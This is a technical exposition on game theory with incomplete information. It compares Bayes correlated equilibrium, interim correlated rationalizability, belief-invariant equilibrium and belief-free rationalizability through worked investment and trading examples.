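φⱼ((aⱼ, a₋ⱼ) | (tⱼ, t₋ⱼ), θ) = νⱼ(a₋ⱼ, t₋ⱼ, θ) / [nⱼ pⱼ(t₋ⱼ, θ | tⱼ)],

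where νⱼ is the conjecture that justifies aⱼ for tⱼ. The signals of type tⱼ are his ICR actions, and all other signals have probability zero.

Because νⱼ agrees with the interim belief, summing φⱼ over a₋ⱼ gives 1/nⱼ. Type tⱼ thus expects to see each of his ICR actions with the same probability, whatever the state and the others' types, so the expansion is payoff-irrelevant. When he sees aⱼ, Bayes' rule multiplies pⱼ by φⱼ, which gives νⱼ/nⱼ, and rescales this to νⱼ. If everyone else takes the action he sees as his signal, aⱼ is a best response, so this is an equilibrium in which each type plays each of his ICR actions after some signal.

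(The formula divides by zero at combinations that tⱼ thinks impossible, and Bergemann and Morris leave φⱼ undefined there. We can let φⱼ draw each player's signal independently, with equal probabilities, from the ICR actions of his type. This preserves payoff-irrelevance and the support assumption.)

In the construction for the game with up and down, player 1 sees "up" or "down" with probability 1/2 each in either state. When he sees "up", he believes that player 2 has seen "left" if the state is 1 and "right" if it is 2. Player 2 also sees each of her signals with probability 1/2 in either state.

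With a single payoff state, ICR reduces to correlated rationalizability, and the theorem reduces to Brandenburger and Dekel's result of 1987.

### Should a conjecture link actions to the state?

Ely and Pęski use a stricter form of rationalizability for two players, which Dekel and colleagues extend to any number and call interim independent rationalizability. Here a player must believe that each opponent's action depends on that opponent's type and on nothing else. Writing σⱼ(aⱼ | tⱼ) for the probability that he expects type tⱼ to choose aⱼ, his conjecture must have the form

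νᵢ(a₋ᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) = pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) × Π σⱼ(aⱼ | tⱼ),

with the product running over the other players.

Under this rule player 1 can't justify up in the null structure. Player 2 has only one type, so she goes left with the same probability in both states, and up succeeds half the time, which is worse than 3/5 for certain. But suppose each player has two types, A and B, with these joint probabilities:

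| Types of players 1 and 2 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| A, B | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| B, A | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| B, B | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Every type still assigns probability 1/2 to each state, and everybody is certain of this, so the belief hierarchies are the same as before and the types are redundant. If player 1 is type A and expects player 2 to go left as type A and right as type B, up succeeds with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. This is more than 3/5, so up is now rationalizable in the strict sense too.

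ICR gives the same answer for both structures. Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same belief hierarchy have the same ICR actions in every game, even if they belong to different type spaces. In the first round, a player may believe that the others' actions vary with the state in any way, so only his belief about the state matters. The others' surviving actions then depend only on their first-order beliefs, so in the second round only his joint belief about the state and those first-order beliefs matters, and so on up the hierarchy.

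The proof must translate a conjecture from one type space to another. For each state and each list of the others' lower-order beliefs, it averages the actions that the conjecture assigns to all types with those beliefs, then assigns that average to the corresponding types in the new space. Payoffs depend on actions and the state but not directly on types, so each action gives the same expected payoff as before.

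The case for independence is that people can act only on what they have observed. If the type space lists everything the players observe, a player who believes that an uninformed opponent's action will follow the state is believing in a coincidence. Dekel and colleagues themselves give an example of where such beliefs lead. Two states are equally likely, and each of two players can bet or refuse. Betting costs 1. If both bet, player 2 pays player 1 an extra 3 in state 1, and player 1 pays player 2 the same in state 2. Player 1 can conjecture that player 2 will bet only in state 1, so that betting earns him an expected 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Player 2 can conjecture the reverse. So both may bet, each expecting the other to bet only in the state where the other loses. Under independence, the payments of 3 cancel out on average, so betting has an expected loss of 1 and neither player bets.

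ICR has another drawback in Ely and Pęski's own game, where failing to coordinate carries a penalty of 10. Under the strict concept, both players play safe in the null structure. Under ICR, a player can always believe that the other's action will match the state as required, so the two risky actions survive for every type in every type space. An analyst who uses ICR could therefore never predict safe play in this game, whatever he knew about the players' information.

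In defence of ICR, Dekel and colleagues extend an argument that Aumann made about games with three or more players. Player 3's beliefs about what players 1 and 2 will do may be correlated, even if those two players act independently. Dekel and colleagues treat nature, which chooses the state, as another player. They see no reason why player 1's uncertainty about whether player 2 goes left or right must be independent of his uncertainty about the state, if he has no idea what determines player 2's choice.

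They also consider a compromise, which lets a player link his opponents' actions to each other but not to the state. Suppose the betting game also has a bystander, who learns the state and whose choice affects nobody's payoff. Player 1 can think that player 2's action is correlated with the bystander's and the bystander's with the state, so betting becomes rationalizable again. An analyst who adopts the compromise would therefore have to list everyone a player might think well informed, even people with no part in the game. This is a good objection to the compromise but not to full independence, under which the bystander makes no difference.

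The two sides are closer than the examples suggest, because a correlation that looks unexplained in a small type space can be explained in a larger one. Dekel and colleagues prove that the ICR actions are exactly those consistent with common certainty of the type space and of everyone's rationality. To get the strict concept, they must add common certainty that all conjectures are independent. But a referee pointed out to them that in the enlarged model they use for the proof of the ICR result, where a player's type also fixes his action, each player's action is rationalizable in the strict sense. The equivalence theorem has the same implication, since the equilibrium strategies of an expansion depend only on types and signals.

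The choice therefore depends on how the analyst arrived at the type space. An experimenter who controls everything her subjects see has good reason to insist on independence. An analyst who has estimated what firms believe about demand, but doesn't know what else their managers observe, is safer with ICR. Dekel and colleagues report that the two concepts agree in games with strategic complementarities, such as the investment game, where a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the others.

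### Players who agree about the signals

If the players share a prior over the payoff-irrelevant signals, the possible outcomes are the belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibria (BIBCE). A BIBCE is a decision rule σ that satisfies obedience and also belief-invariance, which requires that for every player i, type tᵢ and action aᵢ the sum

Σ σ((aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | (tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), θ), over all a₋ᵢ,

does not vary with t₋ᵢ or θ. A player's recommendation then teaches him nothing about the state or the others' types. The rule behind the figure of 9/16 fails this test, since type b hears "invest" with probability 1 in the good state and 2/9 in the bad one.

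Bergemann and Morris prove that, for an information structure with a common prior, σ is a BIBCE if and only if some payoff-irrelevant common-prior expansion has a Bayes Nash equilibrium that induces σ. Liu had already proved a version without a common prior and discussed the version with one.

The proof for Bayes correlated equilibrium still works, with one addition to each half. In the half that uses the recommendations as signals, σ is belief-invariant exactly when the expansion is payoff-irrelevant. In the other half, the probability that type tᵢ takes aᵢ is the sum of the probabilities of the signals that lead him to take it. If none of those probabilities varies with the state or the others' types, their sum doesn't either.

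Belief-invariance adds linear equations to the linear inequalities of obedience, so finding the largest or smallest probability of an action is still a linear programme. Every Bayes Nash equilibrium of the original game is a BIBCE. Every action that a type takes in a BIBCE is ICR, because the type's belief after hearing the recommendation is a conjecture that meets all three conditions. But an ICR action need not be played in any BIBCE. In Aumann's zero-sum game all six actions are ICR, but under the common prior only top and left are played in a BIBCE.

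The game with up and down shows how much a common prior allows and where it stops. Suppose player 1 plays up with probability r, and player 2 goes left with probability q. By belief-invariance, r and q are the same in both states. Player 1 still thinks the states equally likely when he hears "up", so he obeys only if

P(left | up, state 1) + P(right | up, state 2) ≥ 6/5.

Up and left can't occur together in state 1 with probability above q, nor up and right in state 2 with probability above 1 − q. The left side is therefore at most q/r + (1 − q)/r = 1/r, and r is at most 5/6. The following rule reaches that limit:

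| | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

In each state, player 1 hears "up" with probability 5/6 and player 2 hears "left" with probability 1/2, so neither learns anything about the state. After "up", player 1 expects exactly 3/5 from obeying, and after "down" he knows that playing up would fail. Without extra signals he never plays up. If the signals could also inform player 2 of the state, she could always match it, and he could always play up.

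Forges (2006) and Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya (2010) had already studied decision rules that satisfy obedience and belief-invariance. Their belief-invariant Bayesian solution also requires the recommendations to depend only on the players' types. In the null structure the types never vary, so the recommendations can't depend on the state. Up then succeeds half the time at best, and the limit of 5/6 falls to 0.

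The two definitions coincide when the players' types together determine the state. Otherwise, like the earlier compromise, the older definition lets the players' actions be correlated with each other but with the state only through their types, and it is open to the same objection.

BIBCE also lets an analyst leave out the correlating device that Liu separates from the non-redundant information structure. Morris and Ui note that, whatever the device, every Bayes Nash equilibrium of the full game has the same outcome as some BIBCE of the non-redundant game.

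### Investment with uninformative signals

Bergemann and Morris solve the investment game under these two concepts for any cost c and any larger return x. A player is willing to invest if he thinks investing will succeed with probability at least c/x. They show that investing is ICR for a type if and only if the good state is repeated common (c/x)-belief for that type.

To prove this, suppose we know the set of types for which "invest" has survived n rounds. The conjecture most favourable to investing is that the other player invests whenever his type is in this set. So "invest" survives the next round for exactly those types that assign probability at least c/x to both the state being good and the other player's type being in the set. Starting from the set of all types and repeating this step gives, in order, the conditions that define repeated common (c/x)-belief.

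Let F₁ and F₂ be the sets of types that meet all these conditions, and let each player invest exactly when his type is in his set. A type in F₁ assigns probability at least c/x to the event that the state is good and the other player invests, so he is willing to invest. A type outside F₁ assigns this event probability less than c/x, since otherwise he would belong in F₁, so he stays out. The same holds for player 2. These strategies form a Bayes Nash equilibrium, and hence a BIBCE. No BIBCE has more investment, because every action played in a BIBCE is ICR. In the BIBCE with the least investment, nobody ever invests.

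In this game, payoff-irrelevant signals can't raise investment above its level in the best equilibrium. They can only move the players between equilibria. For example, if two investors with noisy signals see the same coin toss, they could invest after g only when the coin lands heads, which halves the probability of investing from 3/8 to 3/16.

The table below shows how the highest probability that a given player invests depends on x when c = 1. It also includes the structure in which both players see the same draw.

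| Return x | Null structure | Noisy structure | Shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 2 to just below 8/3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| From 8/3 to just below 4 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| From 4 to just below 10 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When x is between 4 and 10, uninformed players can always invest, while informed players stay out after an unfavourable signal. More information can therefore raise or lower the limit.

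In the running example, where x = 3, an analyst who can rule out signals about payoffs gets much lower limits than under Bayes correlated equilibrium. He doesn't need to know about the rumours, fashions or coin tosses the players might use to coordinate.

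## Extra signals without a common prior

An analyst who allows signals about payoffs can still bound the probability of investment if the players agree on how those signals arise. With c = 1 and x = 3, uninformed players invest with probability at most 3/4, and players with noisy signals with probability at most 9/16. These limits depend on signals arriving as often as the players expect. Suppose two uninformed investors both think that a columnist predicts the state correctly with probability 3/4. Each expects a favourable prediction with probability 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. After a favourable prediction, each gives the good state probability 1/2 and is willing to invest if the other does. If the columnist in fact always predicts a good state, both always invest.

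If the investors may also disagree with each other about the columnist, the analyst can no longer say how often a player will invest, but he can still say which types might.

### Deleting actions by what a type thinks possible

Bergemann and Morris call the remaining actions belief-free rationalizable (BFR). They find them by deleting actions in rounds, as for interim correlated rationalizability (ICR), but they allow more conjectures. At the start, BFRᵢ⁰(tᵢ) contains all of player i's actions. An action survives round n + 1 for type tᵢ if it is a best response to some conjecture νᵢ that meets two conditions:

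- νᵢ(a₋ᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) > 0 only if the action of every other player j is in BFRⱼⁿ(tⱼ);
- Σ νᵢ(a₋ᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) > 0, summed over a₋ᵢ, only if pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) > 0.

Under ICR, the sum in the second condition had to equal pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ). Here it can be any number, as long as it is zero wherever pᵢ is zero. The procedure therefore uses only the support of a type's belief, the set of combinations (t₋ᵢ, θ) to which the type gives positive probability. Two type spaces with the same types and supports lead to the same BFR actions in every game. The name "belief-free" is slightly misleading, since a type's beliefs about what is impossible still matter.

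In the noisy structure, a player who sees b assigns probability 3/40 to the state being good and the other player having seen g. Under ICR his conjecture must match that probability, so he stays out. Under BFR he may conjecture that both are certain and that the other player will invest, which makes investing worth 2. Type g can conjecture the same, and so can the single type in the null structure. Under BFR, both actions therefore survive every round of elimination for every type in either structure.

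### The equivalence with equilibrium

Bergemann and Morris prove that an action aᵢ is BFR for type tᵢ if and only if some expansion has an equilibrium in which tᵢ chooses aᵢ after some signal in Sᵢ(tᵢ). The players may disagree about how the signals arise, and the signals may be informative about payoffs. The support assumption still applies.

One half of the proof uses the same induction as for ICR, except that a signal may now change a type's belief about the state and the others' types. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of zero stays zero, so the player's conjecture still meets the second condition, and his equilibrium action survives every round.

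The other half builds signals out of conjectures. For each BFR action aⱼ of each type tⱼ, choose a conjecture νⱼ that justifies it and expects only BFR actions. Let nⱼ be the number of BFR actions of tⱼ. The signals are again the names of actions, and player j believes that

φⱼ((aⱼ, a₋ⱼ) | (tⱼ, t₋ⱼ), θ) = ε νⱼ(a₋ⱼ, t₋ⱼ, θ) / [nⱼ pⱼ(t₋ⱼ, θ | tⱼ)],

where ε is a positive number smaller than every positive probability in the type space. When tⱼ sees aⱼ, Bayes' rule multiplies this by pⱼ and rescales the result, which gives him exactly the belief νⱼ.

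The formula printed in the 2017 article omits the division by pⱼ, although the article's proof for ICR includes it. Without the division, the signal doesn't lead to the right belief. Suppose a type assigns probability 1/4 to the good state and the signal should raise this to 1/2. The printed formula makes the signal equally likely in both states, so the type's belief stays at 1/4.

In the ICR construction, the probabilities of the signals add up to 1 for every combination of types and state. Here the conjectures need not average out to the type's original belief, so a factor ε keeps the total below 1, and a further signal takes up the rest. In the article, all players see this leftover signal together, and each may choose any action that is best for him. But what is best for him depends on what the others do after the same signal, so the players face a new game and need an equilibrium of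 that game too.

The ICR construction can supply one. Let mⱼ(t₋ⱼ, θ) be the probability that the conjectures νⱼ give to t₋ⱼ and θ, averaged over the nⱼ actions of type tⱼ. If tⱼ learns only that the leftover case has occurred, his belief is

qⱼ(t₋ⱼ, θ | tⱼ) = [pⱼ(t₋ⱼ, θ | tⱼ) − ε mⱼ(t₋ⱼ, θ)] / (1 − ε).

These beliefs form their own type space, in which every type has at least one ICR action. We replace the leftover signal with a second, marked set of action names and draw these as in the proof for ICR, using conjectures that agree with qⱼ. Each marked action is then a best response if the other players follow their marked signals. We can assign any signals that the support assumption allows to combinations that a type thinks impossible.

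The null structure gives a small example. Let the conjecture for "invest" be that the state is good and the other player invests. Let the one for "stay out" keep the prior and expect the other to stay out. With ε = 1/5, both players see the same signal, with these probabilities:

| Signal | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 2/5 | 0 |
| Stay out | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Leftover | 1/2 | 9/10 |

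After "invest" each player is certain of the good state, and after "stay out" he still gives it probability 1/4. In the leftover case he gives it probability 5/32, which is below 1/3, so staying out is his only ICR action. The two players agree about the signals here, but they would have to disagree if their conjectures conflicted, as in a bet that each expects to win.

### Who might invest

Bergemann and Morris determine when investing is BFR in a larger class of coordination games. A player who invests pays c, and if both invest, player i receives xᵢ(θ). Every state is either good, meaning that both players' returns exceed c, or bad, meaning that both are below c. Staying out is always BFR. Investing is BFR for a type if and only if the good states are a common possibility for him, meaning that he thinks a good state is possible, thinks it possible that the state is good and the other player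 thinks a good state is possible, and so on.

To prove this, suppose we know the types for which "invest" has survived n rounds. If type tᵢ thinks it possible that the state is good and the other player's type is in this set, he can conjecture that this is certain and that the other player will invest, which makes investing profitable. If he thinks it impossible, then in every case he considers possible, either the state is bad or the other player stays out, so investing loses under any conjecture. Starting with all types and repeating this step gives the successive conditions for common possibility.

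When two players share a prior over states and types, only the first condition matters. If a type of player 1 thinks the good state possible, then some type of player 2 occurs together with it in the good state with positive probability. That type of player 2 must also think this combination possible, so all the later conditions hold. Every type in the null and noisy structures thinks the good state possible, so they may all invest.

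Without a common prior, the later conditions matter. Suppose player 1 has a single type, who thinks the state may be good but is certain that player 2 is a pessimist, a type certain that the state is bad. In fact player 2 is open-minded, thinks the state may be good and knows what player 1 believes. The first round deletes "invest" for the pessimist. The second round deletes it for player 1, who expects to meet a pessimist. The third round deletes it for the open-minded player 2, who now expects player 1 to stay out. Both players think the project may be good, but no extra signal can lead either of them to invest.

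Investing is BFR for every type even if joint success returns only 1.01 instead of 3, because a player who is certain of success still gains 0.01. With that return, uninformed players who agree about their signals can invest with probability at most 1.01 × 1/4, or about 25%. Under ICR, the return would have to be at least 4 for an uninformed player to invest.

### Can players be in equilibrium and still disagree?

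In an equilibrium each player knows how the others' actions depend on their types and signals. The theorem also allows players' priors to differ, which is odd, because players who know each other's strategies might be expected to have learned the probabilities of the states as well. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) develop this objection in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*. They assume that players reach equilibrium by playing a game many times and observing what happens. Observations informative enough to teach players the others' strategies will usually teach them the distribution of the states too.

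In one of their examples, nature chooses L or R with equal probability, and only a column player sees the choice. She gets 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise, so she plays l after L and r after R. Each of two row players can take a safe 3/4 or gamble. The first wins 1 if the column player plays l, and the second wins 1 if she plays r. Suppose the first row player believes L has probability 0.9 and the second believes R does. Both know the column player's strategy, so each expects to win with probability 0.9, and both gamble. This is a Nash equilibrium with different priors.

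But this behavior would not last if the players could see each other's actions. The column player plays l half the time, so each gamble wins half the time, and both row players would switch to the safe action, which pays 3/4. Under a common prior they could not both gamble, since L and R can't both have probability 3/4 or more.

The argument depends on what the players observe. If they see nature's move after every round, their beliefs about it must be correct in any steady state. If they see nothing, wrong beliefs can persist, but so can almost any behaviour, including behaviour that is not an equilibrium under any prior. Neither case gives much support to equilibrium with different priors. One exception is a two-player game where each player's payoff depends only on the actions and his own type, and each regards the types as independent. Every equilibrium with different priors is then also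 an equilibrium under some common prior, because a player's opinion about the odds of his own type doesn't affect his choice, so we can replace it with his opponent's opinion.

Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine raise a second problem. Suppose we replace nature with an extra player who is indifferent between all her moves and happens to choose them with the same odds as nature. The game is essentially the same, but in an equilibrium the other players must know her strategy, so they can no longer disagree about the odds. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine concede that players who reach equilibrium by reasoning alone might keep different priors, but they think this is a weak defence, because it is unclear how reasoning would select one of several equilibria, and finding one can take a lot of information and calculation. They still think some situations are better modelled without a common prior.

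Bergemann and Morris acknowledge the tension and reply that they don't recommend equilibrium with different priors as a description of behaviour. They ask what an analyst could exclude even if he granted the "strong (and perhaps unjustified)" assumption of equilibrium. The theorem implies that he could exclude only what the deletion of actions already excludes. A critic who rejects the assumption therefore has no reason to exclude anything that BFR allows.

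This answers the charge of incoherence well, but learning still matters when choosing a solution concept. If investors have read the same columnist for twenty years and seen how the projects turned out, they should roughly agree about his accuracy, and Bayes correlated equilibrium is the better tool. If the columnist is new, or the investors rarely learn the results, they have little reason to agree.

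### Starting from rationality instead

We can also get the same predictions without using equilibrium. In *Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (2003), the analyst specifies a set Δ of admissible beliefs for each type, then deletes, round by round, every action that is not a best response to an admissible belief about the others' remaining actions. Battigalli and Siniscalchi call the result Δ-rationalizability. The analyst could require that a player's beliefs come from a particular prior, or that everyone assigns probability zero to certain states. He could also restrict beliefs about behaviour, for example by requiring bidders to think that any bid above the lowest possible valuation has some chance of winning. If he restricts only beliefs about payoff types, some action always survives for every type, but restrictions on beliefs about behaviour can contradict the players' rationality,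 in which case no action survives.

In games where everyone acts once, Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that the Δ-rationalizable actions are exactly those that can occur in a Bayes Nash equilibrium of some type space consistent with Δ. BFR is the special case in which Δ allows each type every belief that gives probability zero to whatever he originally thought impossible.

Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive Epistemology and Solution Concepts for Games with Asymmetric Information*, show what an analyst has to assume about the players to arrive at this procedure, namely that they maximise their expected payoffs, that their beliefs are in Δ, and that both facts are common belief. If Δ fixes each type's exact beliefs about the state and the others' types, the procedure gives ICR. If Δ allows all beliefs, the procedure deletes an action when some mixture of the remaining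 ones does strictly better in every state and against every remaining action of the others.

Ziegler (2021), in *Informational Robustness of Common Belief in Rationality*, considers an analyst who assumes only that the players commonly believe in each other's rationality and doesn't know their information structure. For any given structure, the analyst would predict the ICR actions. Ziegler proves that the ICR actions from all structures consistent with Δ, taken together, are exactly the Δ-rationalizable actions.

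In one direction, we drop the signals from the conjecture that supports an ICR action. This leaves a belief in Δ about the state and the others' types and actions, and the action is still a best response. In the other direction, we let each of a player's signals name one of his Δ-rationalizable actions. After each signal, we give him the belief that justifies the named action, with each opponent's signal naming the action he expects from that opponent. No leftover signal is necessary, because Ziegler specifies the belief after each signal directly and doesn't derive it from an earlier belief.

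The theorem of Bergemann and Morris follows when Δ restricts only the supports. The range of possible actions is therefore the same whether the analyst assumes equilibrium or only common belief in rationality, so the objection to equilibrium without a common prior doesn't affect it. (The two papers use the same name for different things. What Ziegler calls belief-free rationalizability has no restrictions on beliefs at all, and Bergemann and Morris call it ex post rationalizability.)

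### When the prediction becomes useful

Bergemann and Morris describe BFR as permissive by design. In the investment game, an analyst who uses it with either the null or the noisy structure learns nothing, because it allows every type to take any action. BFR also gives no probabilities, so he can't use it to judge whether to expect investment in one case out of ten or in nine. To get a useful prediction, he has to know something the players have ruled out.

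Suppose player 1 is uninformed, while player 2 has an engineer who never reports a flaw in a good project and reports one in half of the bad projects. Player 2 sees a report with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. He is then certain that the state is bad, and no further signal can persuade him to invest, however he interprets it. So if the reports arrive at these rates, player 2 invests with probability at most 5/8. An analyst who assumed a common prior over the extra signals would get the same limit for player 2, because without a report player 2 gives the good state probability 2/5, which is high enough for him to invest if he expects player 1 to invest.

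The prediction depends on whether the player has ruled out a state or only thinks it very unlikely. If the noisy signals are correct with probability 99/100, a player who sees b gives the good state probability 1/298. Investing is still BFR for him, although to invest he would have to see a new signal that he thinks is at least 148.5 times as likely in the good state as in the bad one. If the signals are always correct, investing is no longer BFR after b, so an analyst who rounds 1/298 down to zero gets a different prediction.

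Δ-rationalizability allows intermediate restrictions on beliefs. An analyst might think that extra signals could raise an uninformed investor's probability for the good state above 1/4, but only up to some limit r. Nobody invests if r is below 1/3, but everybody might if it is 1/3 or more. Van Sloun (2025), in *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information*, studies such intermediate sets of beliefs in games where a player wants to choose either higher or lower actions when others choose higher ones. When higher beliefs lead to higher choices, the lowest and highest actions that survive each round are the best responses to the lowest and highest beliefs, so the analyst has to check only one belief for each end of the range.

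Knowing what players rule out can even determine the outcome. Battigalli and Siniscalchi give an example in which a planner wants to give an object to whichever of two agents values it more. The agents know which of them that is, but the planner doesn't. Agent 1 values the object at 2 or 3, and agent 2 values it at 1 or 2, always less than agent 1 does. So if agent 1's value is 2, agent 1 is certain that agent 2's is 1, and if agent 2's value is 2, agent 2 is certain that agent 1's is 3. Otherwise, each agent thinks both values of the other are possible.

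Each agent first chooses whether to take part. If only one does, he gets the object free. If both do, each pays a fee below 1/4 and bids 1, 2 or 3, and the higher bidder wins and pays his bid. In a tie, each gets the object with probability 1/4, and otherwise nobody does. The agents reason as follows:

1. Agent 2 never bids 3, which is more than the object is worth to him, and neither does an agent 1 with value 2.
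2. An agent 1 with value 3 therefore takes part and bids 2. He gains 1 if the other bids 1 and 1/4 if the other bids 2, which covers the fee in either case.
3. An agent 2 with value 2 is certain that he faces this opponent. He could at best tie at a price equal to his own value, so he stays out. An agent 2 with value 1 either stays out or bids 1.
4. An agent 1 with value 2 is certain that the other's value is 1, so he takes part and bids 1.
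5. An agent 2 with value 1 now expects a bid of 1 or 2. Taking part would cost him the fee and gain him nothing, so he stays out too.

Agent 1 gets the object and pays nothing. The planner can predict this without knowing what probabilities the agents assign to the values they think possible.

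## Four solution concepts compared in trade and in linear games

In the investment game with noisy signals, a cost of 1 and a return of 3, the prediction depends on which of the four solution concepts the analyst uses: Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE), its belief-invariant version (BIBCE), interim correlated rationalizability (ICR) or belief-free rationalizability (BFR).

| | Signals may inform about payoffs | Signals only correlate actions |
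|---|---|---|
| Common prior over the signals | BCE: a player invests with probability at most 9/16 | BIBCE: a player invests with probability at most 3/8 |
| No common prior over the signals | BFR: both types may invest | ICR: only type g may invest |

Dropping the common prior or allowing signals about payoffs can only add possible actions, but neither BCE nor ICR always allows more actions than the other. In the investment game, type b sometimes invests in some BCE, but investing is not ICR for that type. In a trading game, accepting a trade can be ICR even though nobody accepts in any BCE.

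In the investment game, the same types can invest under BIBCE and ICR, so the set of predictions grows mainly when signals may carry information about payoffs. In the trade game, the predictions depend instead on whether players share a common prior.

### A bet that both players expect to win

In the trading games of Bergemann and Morris, two players each accept or reject a trade, which takes place only if both accept. Player i then receives xᵢ(θ), which can be negative. Accepting costs c, even if the other player rejects. In each state, xᵢ(θ) is above c for one player and below c for the other, so exactly one player gains from the trade.

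Let c = 0.1, and suppose player 2 pays player 1 one unit in state 1 and player 1 pays player 2 one unit in state 2. Each player thinks he has a 0.6 chance of gaining. If he expects the other to accept, accepting earns him 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 on average. So even without extra signals, there is an equilibrium in which both accept, although the trade only moves one unit between them and costs them 0.2 in total.

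With a common prior this can't happen. Take any BCE. Let Pᵢ be the probability that player i accepts, and let Gᵢ be his expected receipts from trades that take place, counting all other cases as zero. A player who hears "accept" must do at least as well by accepting as by rejecting, which gives him zero. Adding these obedience conditions over all of player i's types gives Gᵢ ≥ cPᵢ, and adding the two players' conditions gives

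G₁ + G₂ ≥ c(P₁ + P₂).

Under a common prior, both players average over the same probabilities, so G₁ + G₂ is the average of x₁(θ) + x₂(θ) over the trades that take place. In the bet, x₁(θ) + x₂(θ) is always zero, so P₁ and P₂ must be zero. In the only BCE, and therefore the only BIBCE, both players always reject. An extra signal cannot change this if the players agree on how it arises.

The argument also works if x₁(θ) + x₂(θ) is nonzero but below 2c, because two players who both accept pay 2c between them. It does need some such condition, which Bergemann and Morris leave out of their definition of a trading game, writing that their results don't use it. Suppose there are two equally likely states and the trade gives 10 to one player and −1 to the other, with the roles swapped between the states. Exactly one player gains in each state, so this is a trading game by their definition. But an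 uninformed player who expects the other to accept earns 4.5 − c on average, so both accept in equilibrium. An example is two farmers who agree to help whichever of them has the worse harvest, if the payoffs stand for utility, since the help matters more to the one who receives it. *Rationalizable Trade* (Morris and Skiadas, 2000) requires in its version of the result that the two gains never sum to more than zero.

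### Why private information doesn't create trade

The result for two risk-neutral players with a common prior goes back to Geanakoplos and Sebenius's *Don't Bet on It* (1982, journal version 1983). They model a discussion in which each side's willingness to bet gradually reveals what it knows, until one side no longer wants the bet.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove a more general theorem for any number of risk-averse traders and any voluntary way of trading. They assume that the traders have already made every mutually beneficial trade and that each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that a further trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, then everyone must be indifferent to it. Otherwise the traders could have agreed beforehand to make this trade whenever such information arrived, which would have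 benefited someone and harmed nobody.

Their traders may disagree about how likely the states are, provided they agree on how likely each piece of information is in each state. So two optimists who each think they have a 0.6 chance of winning might bet with each other at the outset. Once they have made all the bets they want, news that they interpret in the same way gives them no reason to make more. If they interpret a public announcement differently, as the two readers of the columnist did, they will generally want to trade again.

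Milgrom and Stokey give an example of how a player should reason about the other's willingness to bet. As before, player 1 wins one unit in state 1 and player 2 wins one unit in state 2. A report numbered 1 to 5 is related to the state as follows:

| Report | Probability with state 1 | Probability with state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
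| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Player 1 learns only whether the report is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and player 2 learns whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. If the report is 3, each thinks he will win with probability 2/3. With our cost of 0.1, a naive player accepts. But a more careful player would reason as follows:

1. If player 2 knows that the report is 1, he wins with probability only 1/5, so he rejects.
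2. If player 1 knows that the report is 1 or 2, the bet can therefore take place only if it is 2. He would then win with probability 1/4, so he rejects.
3. By the same reasoning from the other end, player 1 rejects if the report is 5, and player 2 rejects if he knows that it is 4 or 5.
4. If player 1 knows that the report is 3 or 4, the bet can therefore take place only if it is 3. The odds are then even and don't cover the cost, so he rejects. So does player 2 if he knows that the report is 2 or 3.

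### When the players may disagree

The summing argument fails without a common prior, because the two players may use different probabilities to compute their expected gains. Under BFR, the only remaining limit is what each player thinks possible. Bergemann and Morris prove that accepting is BFR for player i if and only if the events "player 1 gains" and "player 2 gains" are a common possibility for him. The proof is the same as for investing, with "the state is good" replaced by "I gain".

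Morris and Skiadas illustrate the condition with two games. In one, two players each receive a card from a shuffled deck, look at it and either deposit 10 dollars or walk away. If both deposit, player 1 collects the 20 dollars if the cards have the same colour, and otherwise player 2 does. Player 1 can deposit with a black card if he thinks player 2 does so only with a black card. Player 2 can deposit with a black card if he thinks player 1 does so only with a red card, and so on, with each strategy justified by the next. Every player always thinks he may win, so the condition holds, but with a common prior nobody deposits in equilibrium.

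In the other game, each player privately opens an envelope containing between 1 and 10 dollars and may offer to swap. A player with 10 dollars can't gain, so he refuses. A player with 9 dollars refuses too, because he could gain only from someone with 10. The argument continues down to 1 dollar, and nobody offers to swap, whatever the players think the odds are. If the amounts have no upper limit and each player thinks that the other may always have more, there is no highest amount from which to start the argument, and any behaviour is rationalizable. The no-trade result for common priors can also fail with infinitely many signals, because its proof adds up expected gains that may be undefined.

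Accepting is ICR under the same common-possibility condition if c is small enough. A player can conjecture that the other accepts only when the player gains, so any positive probability of gaining justifies a sufficiently small cost. Bergemann and Morris describe c as very small but leave this qualification out of their formal statement. If a player thinks that he gains one unit with probability 0.05, he can't justify a cost of 0.1 under ICR, but he can under BFR, because an extra signal might make him certain that he will gain.

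In the example with five reports, accepting is ICR for every type even at a cost of 0.1. If player 2 knows that the report is 1, he can conjecture that player 1 accepts only in state 2, which gives him 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 on average. The earlier argument that everyone rejects did not use a common prior for the extra signals, but it did assume that a player's action depends only on what he knows. The stricter form of rationalizability imposes this independence requirement. Morris and Skiadas also impose it, so trade is not rationalizable here in their framework.

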